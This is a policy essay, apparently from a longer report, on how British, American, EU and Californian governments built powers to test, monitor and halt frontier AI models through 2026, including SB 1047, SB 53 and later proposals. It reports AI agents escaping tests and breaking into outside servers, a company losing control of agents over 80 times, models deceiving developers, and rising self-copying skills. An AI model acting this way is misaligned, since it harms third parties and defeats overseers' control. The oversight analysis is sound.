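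In December 2025 the institute reported that models' success rate on simplified tests of the skills needed to copy themselves across the internet had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. It also reported that a third of the people it surveyed in Britain had used AI for emotional support in the past year. In November 2026 it wrote to Burnham about systems that people might be unable to control.

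Rachovitsa claimed in November 2025 that both institutes now focused only on security risks, and that the British research agenda left little room for work on societal resilience or human influence. She was wrong on some of those subjects, or at least too early, since the persuasion study is about human influence, and the work on self-copying and loss of control is about accidents as much as attacks. The persuasion study is weaker evidence against her claim than it looks, because large experiments take a long time to publish and the institute may have planned this one under its old name. The letter is better evidence, because it concerns the models of 2026 and the institute wrote it for a prime minister who was paying attention.

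Rachovitsa was more accurate on harm to individuals. She compared the institute's public materials before and after the renaming and found that references to "unequal outcomes" and "harming individual welfare" had gone, while "societal impacts" had become "societal resilience". The work the institute now features on its home page covers hacking, persuasion and the partnership with Google DeepMind, but not discrimination. The science did narrow, but mostly where Kyle had announced it would. It is hard to attribute this to the word "security", because a minister gave an explicit instruction on the same day. A minister could have told an "AI Safety Institute" to stop working on bias, and the result would probably have been much the same.

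The American record also makes the word "safety" look less important. NIST dropped it from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations that advises on measurement. One of the consortium's six new task groups still covers the "bias and limitations" of generative tools, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The consortium had published so little about its meetings and results that outsiders cannot tell whether it did more on bias under the old name.

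### The American institute in 2026

In April 2026, ten months after the American institute dropped "safety" from its name, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became its director and left within a week. According to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, the White House abruptly asked him to resign, which some officials attributed to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, and the administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Arvind Raman, who heads NIST, has been acting director since.

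Between the two departures, the institute lost much of its public role. In May it announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, and White House officials told it to take the announcement down while they finished the order on frontier models. After Trump signed that order in June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the institute to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. It kept testing models internally, but a national security memo from the same week left it out of the section on AI threats. In July the White House did not name it among the participants in GOLD EAGLE, the new clearinghouse for software flaws.

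The people behind these decisions had different aims. Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted security agencies to have more say over testing. Some other officials were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work the institute was already doing. David Sacks and other White House advisers worried that too much testing, by anyone, would slow releases. OpenAI argued for giving the institute more money and responsibility. It had a practical reason to prefer a civilian tester because, analysts told the Journal, national security officials might judge a model risky and delay its release.

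The institute had been ordered to stay silent while the June order took effect, but it was still not publishing in early November. Members of Congress had started asking about the silence in August. The institute had also begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted by the Associated Press. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the AP that officials were treating model safety as a national security matter, which calls for secrecy and executive discretion and pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights into the background.

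This is a version of Rachovitsa's worry. The security agencies have not clearly changed what the American institute studies, but they have changed who can read the results. The comparison with Britain does not fit her argument about names well, because the UK AI Security Institute kept publishing while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation stopped for security reasons.

Some of the institute's work has come out through a partner. In February 2025, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, it signed a joint research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for models. Their first product appeared after the institute had changed names twice and become CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes this product, a test of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem. Unlike earlier tests, which asked models for plainly harmful things,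 DualChem asks realistic questions with ambiguous uses, such as how to make a particular protein when the same process could yield a medicine or something dangerous.

Scale ran about thirty frontier models through the test. They answered about half of the questions correctly on average, and the best got about two-thirds. Their judgements of how dangerous a question was differed widely from the experts'. When a model recognised that a question could have a harmful use, it usually answered anyway. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. A safeguard that catches only explicit requests will miss a patient user who asks innocent-looking questions. The scores do not measure how far a novice would get with the answers in a real laboratory.

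DualChem is useful because its questions are not public, so developers cannot train their models on them. But it has little bearing on the failures of 2026, which involved agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act, even on a task as simple as booking a flight. A tester who checks only that the agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake made along the way. Catching such mistakes takes a record of every step and staff to read it.

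Congress could make the institute more secure. Roll Call reports that Obernolte's bill to put it into law would also authorise its funding. But a permanent institute could still go without a director, and statutory status alone would not stop a White House from telling it not to publish.

### How British testers lost access and got it back

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to approved partners only. It gave its American evaluators access but left the British institute out of pre-release testing for the first time, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told MPs in a letter that Anthropic had not given the model to any organisation outside the United States, and that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

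Later that month the restriction turned out to be wider. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two smaller GPT-6 models. Politico then reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold their newest models from the British until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request became public the week Burnham was at the UN promoting his institute as a leader in AI safety.

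Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that US officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with allies. This is a fair reason for a short delay, since a model that is very good at hacking could expose weaknesses in the networks of whoever gets it last. A senior official also said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with the years when the British institute routinely tested models before release, though an American review could have come first without anyone announcing it.

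The access came back in October. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had reinstated it after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. On 12 October Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

In his confirmation, Narayan named only one of the models, and it came from Google, while the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. Ministers had never confirmed any general loss of access, so they did not have to explain how it ended. No official has said whether the British institute has now examined Mythos 5.1. The reason for the original refusal is also unclear. According to Butcher, the White House prompted Anthropic to restrict that model, but the company had already withheld it three weeks before the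 request became public, and may have had its own reasons after the government forced it to switch off its newest models in June.

Under these arrangements, British testing before release needs the agreement of the developer and, it now appears, of Washington. Neither has any legal duty to give it. The companies complied with what every early report described as a request, and British officials had no rule to cite in reply. The Indian Express quotes Narayan as saying that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He got the access back within weeks, which suggests that both sides value the relationship. But the next model that alarms American officials could lead to another gap in access, and outside testing would be most useful in such a model's first weeks.

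A British law could solve part of the problem. Parliament could require companies to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain. That would give a developer a legal reason to refuse if Washington asked it not to share a model, but it might also put the developer in an impossible position between the two governments. The EU's experience suggests that a law would help less than one would hope, since the EU's cyber agency waited months for American models while export restrictions lasted. A law would at least settle who has to ask whom and stop a company from quietly dropping the arrangement for commercial reasons.

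### The bill that ministers keep promising

After Labour won the 2024 election, the King's Speech that July repeated the party's manifesto aim, saying the government would seek to establish appropriate AI legislation, but it listed no AI bill. In their 2025 history, Ritchie and colleagues proposed a flexible regulator that would work from broad principles. Ministers had still not introduced a bill by early December 2026.

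At Labour's 2026 conference Narayan argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the power supply and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a large language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026) put this claim to lawyers for *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, and John Buyers of the firm CMS said Narayan was overstating the law. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but the remedy is usually a civil claim by the copyright owner, and developers are free to train on material they have licensed.

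The more basic problem is that British copyright law does not cover training done abroad. Getty Images dropped its training claim against Stability AI after accepting that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain. Every leading model that people in Britain use comes from a company that is free to train it elsewhere. The dangers the institute described to Burnham would reach Britain through those models, whether or not companies could legally train them there.

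Narayan was more open to legislation on 12 October, when he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". His speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), opened with the factory inspectors of 1833. He explained that Parliament's laws to protect children in mills had achieved little until the state hired inspectors who could enforce them. He used this history to argue for expert institutions, but it supports a bill equally well, because Britain now has more than a hundred technical experts and no law on frontier models for them to enforce.

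Ministers have instead put AI into the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October Narayan announced amendments covering loss of control, under which organisations would identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Butcher describes the duty as falling on companies that run critical infrastructure. If so, a hospital would have to report an attack by an AI agent, but the agent's developer might not have to report anything to British officials. Neal Swaelens, who runs a security firm, said much would depend on which organisations the duty covers and how it defines an incident. He also noted that an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal took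 months to detect and disclose, and a 24-hour deadline does little about an intrusion that has not been detected.

Burnham set out his plans on AI to senior MPs on 30 November. 10 Downing Street's long account mentions the cyber bill but no frontier AI bill, which a committee of MPs had asked for that month, to be introduced in the next parliamentary session. Until such a bill passes, the institute depends on companies' cooperation and its own ability to attract talent, as the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains.

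### The international network

The institutes formed an international network in 2024 to share methods and test models jointly. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India had all set up institutes by late 2025, though Rachovitsa considered only the British one well resourced. American and British officials proposed removing "safety" from the network's name, and the other members at first refused. The head of South Korea's institute remarked that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". In December 2025, the members adopted a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator.

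The renaming probably did less harm to the network than the American absence from the second and third rounds of joint testing. Most leading closed models are American, and the American institute is the one whose government can ask their developers for access. Without it, the other members can still agree on how to run a test and compare results on models anyone can download, but they can do less to test the models that prompted the network's creation.

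Britain is trying to fill some of the gap. Its institute is drafting international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. This would help countries with no testers of their own a good deal, particularly in judging open models. British staff can also teach other governments how to test closed models, but they presumably cannot share the models themselves, because the companies lend them to the institute under arrangements that Washington has shown it can interrupt.

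## From the SB 1047 veto to SB 53 and its copies in other states

Britain's institute gets access to frontier models only when companies, and lately the White House, allow it, but California can regulate many of the leading developers by law because they are based there. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made it illegal to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder law also written by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco.

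### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It applied to a company that adapted another developer's covered model only if the adaptation cost more than $10 million. These thresholds exempted almost every start-up and university.

Starting before training, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety and security protocol, much like what companies now call a safety framework. The protocol would have had to explain how the developer would prevent "critical harm", meaning mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or comparable harm from a model acting with little human oversight. The developer would also have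 had to publish a redacted copy.

SB 1047 would have required the developer to test before release whether the model could cause critical harm and to take reasonable care to prevent it. The bill would have barred release if an unreasonable risk remained. The developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. A new state board would have issued rules for the audits and updated the thresholds.

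The liability clauses caused much of the argument. The attorney general could seek penalties from a developer whose breach of these duties had caused death, injury or property damage, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. Wiener had already softened the bill in August 2024 by removing its criminal penalties and the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before any harm or imminent danger.

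### Who fought over it, and why Newsom refused

Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* lists the Center for AI Safety, Elon Musk and the Los Angeles Times editorial board as supporters, and Meta, OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi as opponents. It also lists Anthropic as a supporter, which overstates the company's position. After the August changes, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it did not endorse the bill. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, recalls that eight Californian members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening against a state bill.

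Opponents argued that the bill would slow innovation, that the federal government should regulate national security risks, and that companies releasing open models could be held liable for what others did with them. Supporters pointed out that the largest developers had promised much the same things at Seoul that May, including holding back a model whose risks they could not control. They argued that a legal duty would add little burden if the companies meant it. The companies could reasonably reply that a pledge let them decide what "intolerable" risk meant, while SB 1047 would have left a court to decide what was "unreasonable".

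Newsom gave different reasons in his veto message. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, so it could give the public false confidence. He also objected that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and he wanted rules based on evidence about how models' abilities were developing. He did not claim that California should leave the subject to Congress or wait for a catastrophe before acting.

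The second objection, about where a model is deployed, fits SB 1047 badly. Someone could use a chatbot to help make a pathogen even if it isn't deployed in a hospital or a bank, so a rule based on the setting would miss the kind of harm the bill was written to prevent. The worry about small models is better founded, but it is a reason to cover more models.

### The working group and "trust but verify"

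Newsom asked a group of experts to work out an alternative. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. In a March 2025 draft, they recommended that companies disclose risks and vulnerabilities, that independent third parties evaluate models, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that the state consider a system for reporting harmful models to the government (Ramirez, 2025, *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation*).

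The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), came out that June and summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Companies would manage their own risks and disclose how they did it, and outside evaluators, employees and incident reports would help officials check those disclosures.

Verification needed legal backing because, as the working group noted, developers do not always volunteer information about their safety practices and testing before release. The group favoured mandatory third-party evaluations, although companies may be reluctant to grant the access these would require. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) reports that METR had only "limited access" for a 2024 evaluation. The group agreed with Newsom that a model's size alone was a poor basis for regulation and suggested also considering evaluations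 of its risk and its effects once in use.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains, or starts training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes what the law requires. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and review it at least once a year. Before releasing a new or substantially changed model, it must publish a report on the model's abilities, limits and safety assessments. Normally every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

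Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours. The law also bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk, and those employees can sue. Only the attorney general can enforce the rest, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

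Late changes weakened SB 53. Lawmakers cut back the duty to report hacking incidents, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) connects the weakening to industry lobbying. Lawmakers also reduced the number of employees who qualify for whistleblower protection, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Meta, Alphabet, OpenAI and the trade group TechNet still lobbied against the bill, saying they preferred federal rules, while Anthropic backed it, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz thought the law had some thoughtful provisions but was more worried that other states would follow California's example.

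| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, in force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Compute threshold kept; cost test replaced |
| Written safety plan | Required before training; redacted copy public | Published framework, reviewed yearly | Kept |
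| Report on each new model | None for the public | Required before release | New |
| Reports on internal use | None | Summary to the state every three months | New |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required before training | None | Dropped |
| Ban on release | If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | None | Dropped |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | Dropped |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, to the attorney general | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger, to the Office of Emergency Services | Weakened |
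| Harm the law aims to prevent | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Weakened |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, including contractors | Certain employees with safety roles | Weakened |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | Weakened |
| Dedicated state board | Yes | None | Dropped |
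| Public computing cluster, CalCompute | Planned | Planned | Kept |

Governor Newsom's office and Senator Scott Wiener's office both presented SB 53 as following the working group's advice. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Wiener's office, cites the disclosure, incident and whistleblower provisions, which do follow that advice. But the group had also wanted independent evaluation, which SB 53 does not require. SB 53 also kept the threshold of 10^26 operations that Newsom had criticised as too crude and left small specialised models uncovered, so his main published objection to SB 1047 applies about equally well to the law he signed.

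### A break-in under each bill

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in revenue has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. On 1 March, during an internal test, agents running on that model get onto the internet and break into another company's servers. They copy some customer data, but nobody is hurt. The developer's engineers find out on 10 March.

SB 1047 would have applied long before March. The developer would have had a written protocol, an annual audit of its compliance with that protocol, and a working way to shut the model down. The ban on dangerous models would not have applied, because it exempted use exclusively for training or reasonable evaluation. The EU's Act has a similar gap. The 72-hour reporting period would have started on 10 March, or earlier if the developer already had facts that gave it reason to believe there had been an incident. The reporting duty covered autonomous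 behaviour that nobody had requested, provided it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A company's lawyers could have disputed whether the risk had demonstrably increased, but a model that hacked out of a test and into a stranger's servers would probably have met that condition.

Under SB 53, the developer probably doesn't have to file an incident report with the state. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category, for models that deceive their developer to get around safety controls, might apply, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The break-in might appear in the next quarterly summary if the developer's risk assessment discusses it. If the developer's published framework had committed it to isolation that the test environment lacked, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, but only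 after learning of the discrepancy.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Proposals of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break-in | Protocol, shutdown ability and yearly audit in place | Framework published | Independent testing and a demonstrated ability to shut the model down |
| Report due if nobody is hurt | 13 March | None, unless the deception category applies | 12 March, if the state widens its definition of an incident as proposed |
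| Report due if the break-in injures someone | 13 March | 25 March, or 11 March if lives are still in danger | 12 March |
| If the company refuses to stop the model | The attorney general could ask a court for an order | No shutdown power | The state could order an immediate shutdown |

SB 1047 would not necessarily have prevented the break-in. It would have given the developer a deadline for reporting the break-in to officials, but only once the developer had noticed it. The main difference is that the attorney general would have known by mid-March and could have started asking questions.

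### The first year

The example came true in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and the state held that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho. Mission Local reports that the law also did not cover the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models or a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. A spokesperson for Newsom replied that the law was designed to allow updates as threats evolved.

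Developers' reports of qualifying incidents are exempt from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only a yearly summary without names, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to be frank and helps keep attackers from learning about the security flaws that some reports will describe. But it also means that people outside the government can't tell whether the office received fifty reports this year or none.

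Compliance with the published frameworks is not much easier to check. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned before the law took effect that it contained no systematic way to verify companies' claims, and that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but Newsom himself admitted that the bill "does a little, not enough".

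The attorney general, Rob Bonta, eventually acted under much older law. He opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and sued it on 16 November for public nuisance and for breaking the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits misleading and unlawful business practices. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, missed or ignored signs of trouble for weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company days later. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed 27 incidents.

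Bonta's figure of 80 counts losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, and International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that they may not all be attacks on outsiders. No court has ruled on any of the allegations. OpenAI responds in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. But if even half of the 80 involved outside systems, the state learned of them through a subpoena that an incident-reporting law should have made unnecessary.

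Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 as one violation by both OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. California courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of misleading statements, so the total could be far higher. He also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and he is seeking binding orders to change its practices, which would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fine. His office complains that OpenAI still has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

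The Carnegie guide to carrying out SB 53 appeared six days before the suit. Ziosi and colleagues list basic questions the state still has to settle, including which companies the policies should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. They also want more capacity for outside evaluation and enough information about serious incidents. Sorting the reports may be the hardest of these tasks. A lower reporting threshold would have covered the Hugging Face incident, but it would also bring in many trivial escapes, and an emergency office that mostly deals with fires and earthquakes would have to pick out the few that matter.

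Some former opponents now want a stronger law. In August, after its own agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI called for amendments that would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That attack would probably qualify because the agents reached five customer datasets, but an intrusion that exposed nothing confidential might not.

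### New York, Illinois and other states

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the state legislature in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. It was originally the tougher of the two. In September, San Francisco Public Press noted that New York lawmakers had kept stiff fines and extended the bill to models derived from the largest ones. New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill before signing it, and MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, thought Governor Kathy Hochul might use this power to bring RAISE and SB 53 closer together.

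New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's SB 53. The amendments cut the maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. They also removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, which was similar to a provision in SB 1047. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and created an oversight office in its financial regulator. The law takes effect in January 2027.

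By contrast, Illinois's SB 315 adopted the basic structure of published frameworks and incident reports and added yearly independent audits of compliance, beginning in 2028. These are the closest any state law comes to the audits that SB 1047 would have started in 2026. According to Tam, Connecticut covered only whistleblower protection and companies' internal channels for reporting risks. Michigan and Massachusetts have considered similar bills, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus in the state proposals on published safety frameworks.

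The copies of SB 53 show which provisions other politicians would accept. Disclosure requirements spread easily, but the ban on dangerous releases disappeared even in New York, where both houses had voted for it.

### California's second round

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that begin to build the missing verification system. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which would assess models for safety and risk, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. The registry does not by itself require frontier developers to hire a listed auditor.

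On 18 September, after the summer's break-ins, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up both laws and recommend further ones. He asked how California could require outside evaluators, verified frameworks, a "kill switch" and reports of incidents like the recent hacks. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that some of these had been in the bill he vetoed.

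His four-member panel published its recommendations on 18 November. The state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development, training and release. Developers would have to prove they could shut a model down, and the state could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to act. The deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. These details come from CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

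Some proposals go well beyond SB 1047. California could limit recursive self-improvement and make companies disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The panel also wants the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Rif Saurous of METR explained why at a state Senate hearing in October, saying that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories to keep getting work. A surcharge on auditing fees would pay for CalCompute.

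None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills once they return on 7 December. Newsom leaves office in January, but his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Speaking for Anthropic, its chief global affairs officer, Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's first working group, welcomed the report's work on independent evaluation.

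### A defeat or a revision

By one account, the veto was a defeat. SB 1047 would have banned some releases, required audits and created a regulator. *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026), from Stanford Law School, describes SB 53 as disclosure of intentions, with the stronger provisions "politically rejected". SB 53's first year supports much of this. The law was no help in the type of incident that worried officials most, and the attorney general had to rely on subpoenas and consumer law. Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

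The other account treats the veto as a revision that made the policy durable. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that choosing disclosure over technical requirements or approval before release leaves room for experiment and produces the information lawmakers need to write better rules later. Reason is a libertarian group and would likely prefer a narrow law, but Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* similarly argues that disclosure provides information for future policy. It sees SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into enforceable public accountability.

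Three states now have laws of this kind and Congress has a bill, so the second account is right that the law spread. Its weakness is that California's example also helped to reduce a stronger bill that New York had passed. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, New York might have had a stricter model to align with, though Hochul could equally have decided that one state's experiment was enough.

The information argument also looks weaker after a year. The evidence that has moved lawmakers came from Hugging Face, the companies' own disclosures, journalists and Bonta's subpoena, and the law played little part in producing it. Quarterly reports on internal use might have helped, but the public cannot see them. But one year is a short trial, and SB 53 gave Newsom's second panel a working statute to amend. In two months, the panel drafted a plan that would restore the audits, shutdown requirement and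 fast reporting from SB 1047, without having to argue again over whether California should regulate frontier models at all.

The defeat account is stronger on substance, at least for 2025 to 2027. SB 1047 would have taken effect in January 2025 and its audits a year later, before the first known break-ins. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to start it immediately. If Becerra and the legislature do what they have promised, the veto will therefore have delayed those duties by about three years. If they do not, the dropped provisions will have been lost, and the revision account will rest on Illinois's audits and many published frameworks.

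## Whether governments' powers kept pace with the models

The audits and shutdown rules that Newsom vetoed in 2024 may take effect in California in 2028, when they would apply to much stronger models. Other governments have also had delays. To deal with a dangerous model, a government has to know that it exists, obtain the developer's test results, test it independently, learn of any incidents and, if necessary, halt it. By December 2026 the EU had the legal power to do all five, Britain had the legal power to do none, and the US federal government had the legal power only to halt a model.

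### Five powers at four dates

The first three powers matter most before a model's public release, so the table records what officials could do at that stage. "By law" means officials could require developers to cooperate. "By consent" means developers had agreed to cooperate, or had an established channel for cooperation, but could refuse. "Absent" includes cases where a government had passed a law that did not yet apply.

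| Government | Power | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Learn that the model exists | Absent | Absent | By law | By law |
| EU | Obtain test results | Absent | Absent | By consent | By law |
| EU | Test it | Absent | Absent | Absent | By law |
| EU | Hear of an incident | Absent | Absent | By law | By law |
| EU | Halt it | Absent | Absent | Absent | By law |
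| UK | Learn that the model exists | By consent | By consent | By consent | By consent |
| UK | Obtain test results | By consent | By consent | By consent | By consent |
| UK | Test it | By consent | By consent | By consent | By consent |
| UK | Hear of an incident | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| UK | Halt it | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| US federal | Learn that the model exists | Absent | By law | By consent | By consent |
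| US federal | Obtain test results | Absent | By law | By consent | By consent |
| US federal | Test it | Absent | By consent | By consent | By consent |
| US federal | Hear of an incident | Absent | Absent | Absent | By consent |
| US federal | Halt it | Absent | Absent | Absent | By law |
| California | Learn that the model exists | Absent | Absent | Absent | By law |
| California | Obtain test results | Absent | Absent | Absent | By law |
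| California | Test it | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| California | Hear of an incident | Absent | Absent | Absent | By law |
| California | Halt it | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

By a crude count, officials had legal power in none of the twenty combinations at the end of 2023, two at the end of both 2024 and 2025, and nine by December 2026. The total stayed at two in 2025 because the EU's first two duties began to apply in the same year that President Trump ended Biden's two.

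Some of the marks are judgement calls. Biden signed his order in October 2023 but gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports, so the federal reporting duty counts from 2024. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so it misses the 2025 column. Washington's power to halt models comes from a 2018 export law, but nobody had used that law against a model before June 2026, and it covered only access by foreigners. The EU's powers are the most complete, though lawyers still dispute whether they cover a model that its developer is only testing.

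The British entries never change, but the institute's access to models did. In May 2024, MPs found that it had been unable to examine some developers' models before release, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. In May 2026, a minister said it had engaged with every frontier company before deployment, including on Mythos, according to Westminster Brief. That September, a company declined to give it access to Mythos 5.1. Until then, companies' consent had given Britain better access than any legal duty gave Washington in those years.

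### What the models gained in the same years

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one capabilities index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) show the best score rising from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and then to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is a gain of about 16 points in the first 21 months and about 25 in the next 21. Progress on this index did not slow while governments legislated, but the index does not measure how much riskier the models became.

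METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put an early version of Mythos at 16 hours or more. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and a correction in March lowered recent values by up to a fifth. A model that succeeds half the time is also far from reliable enough for a company to let it do the job unsupervised.

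The British institute's test of self-copying skills is closer to a danger that governments worry about. Success on the test rose about twelvefold between 2023 and 2025, though a model that passes its simplified tasks might still fail against real defences.

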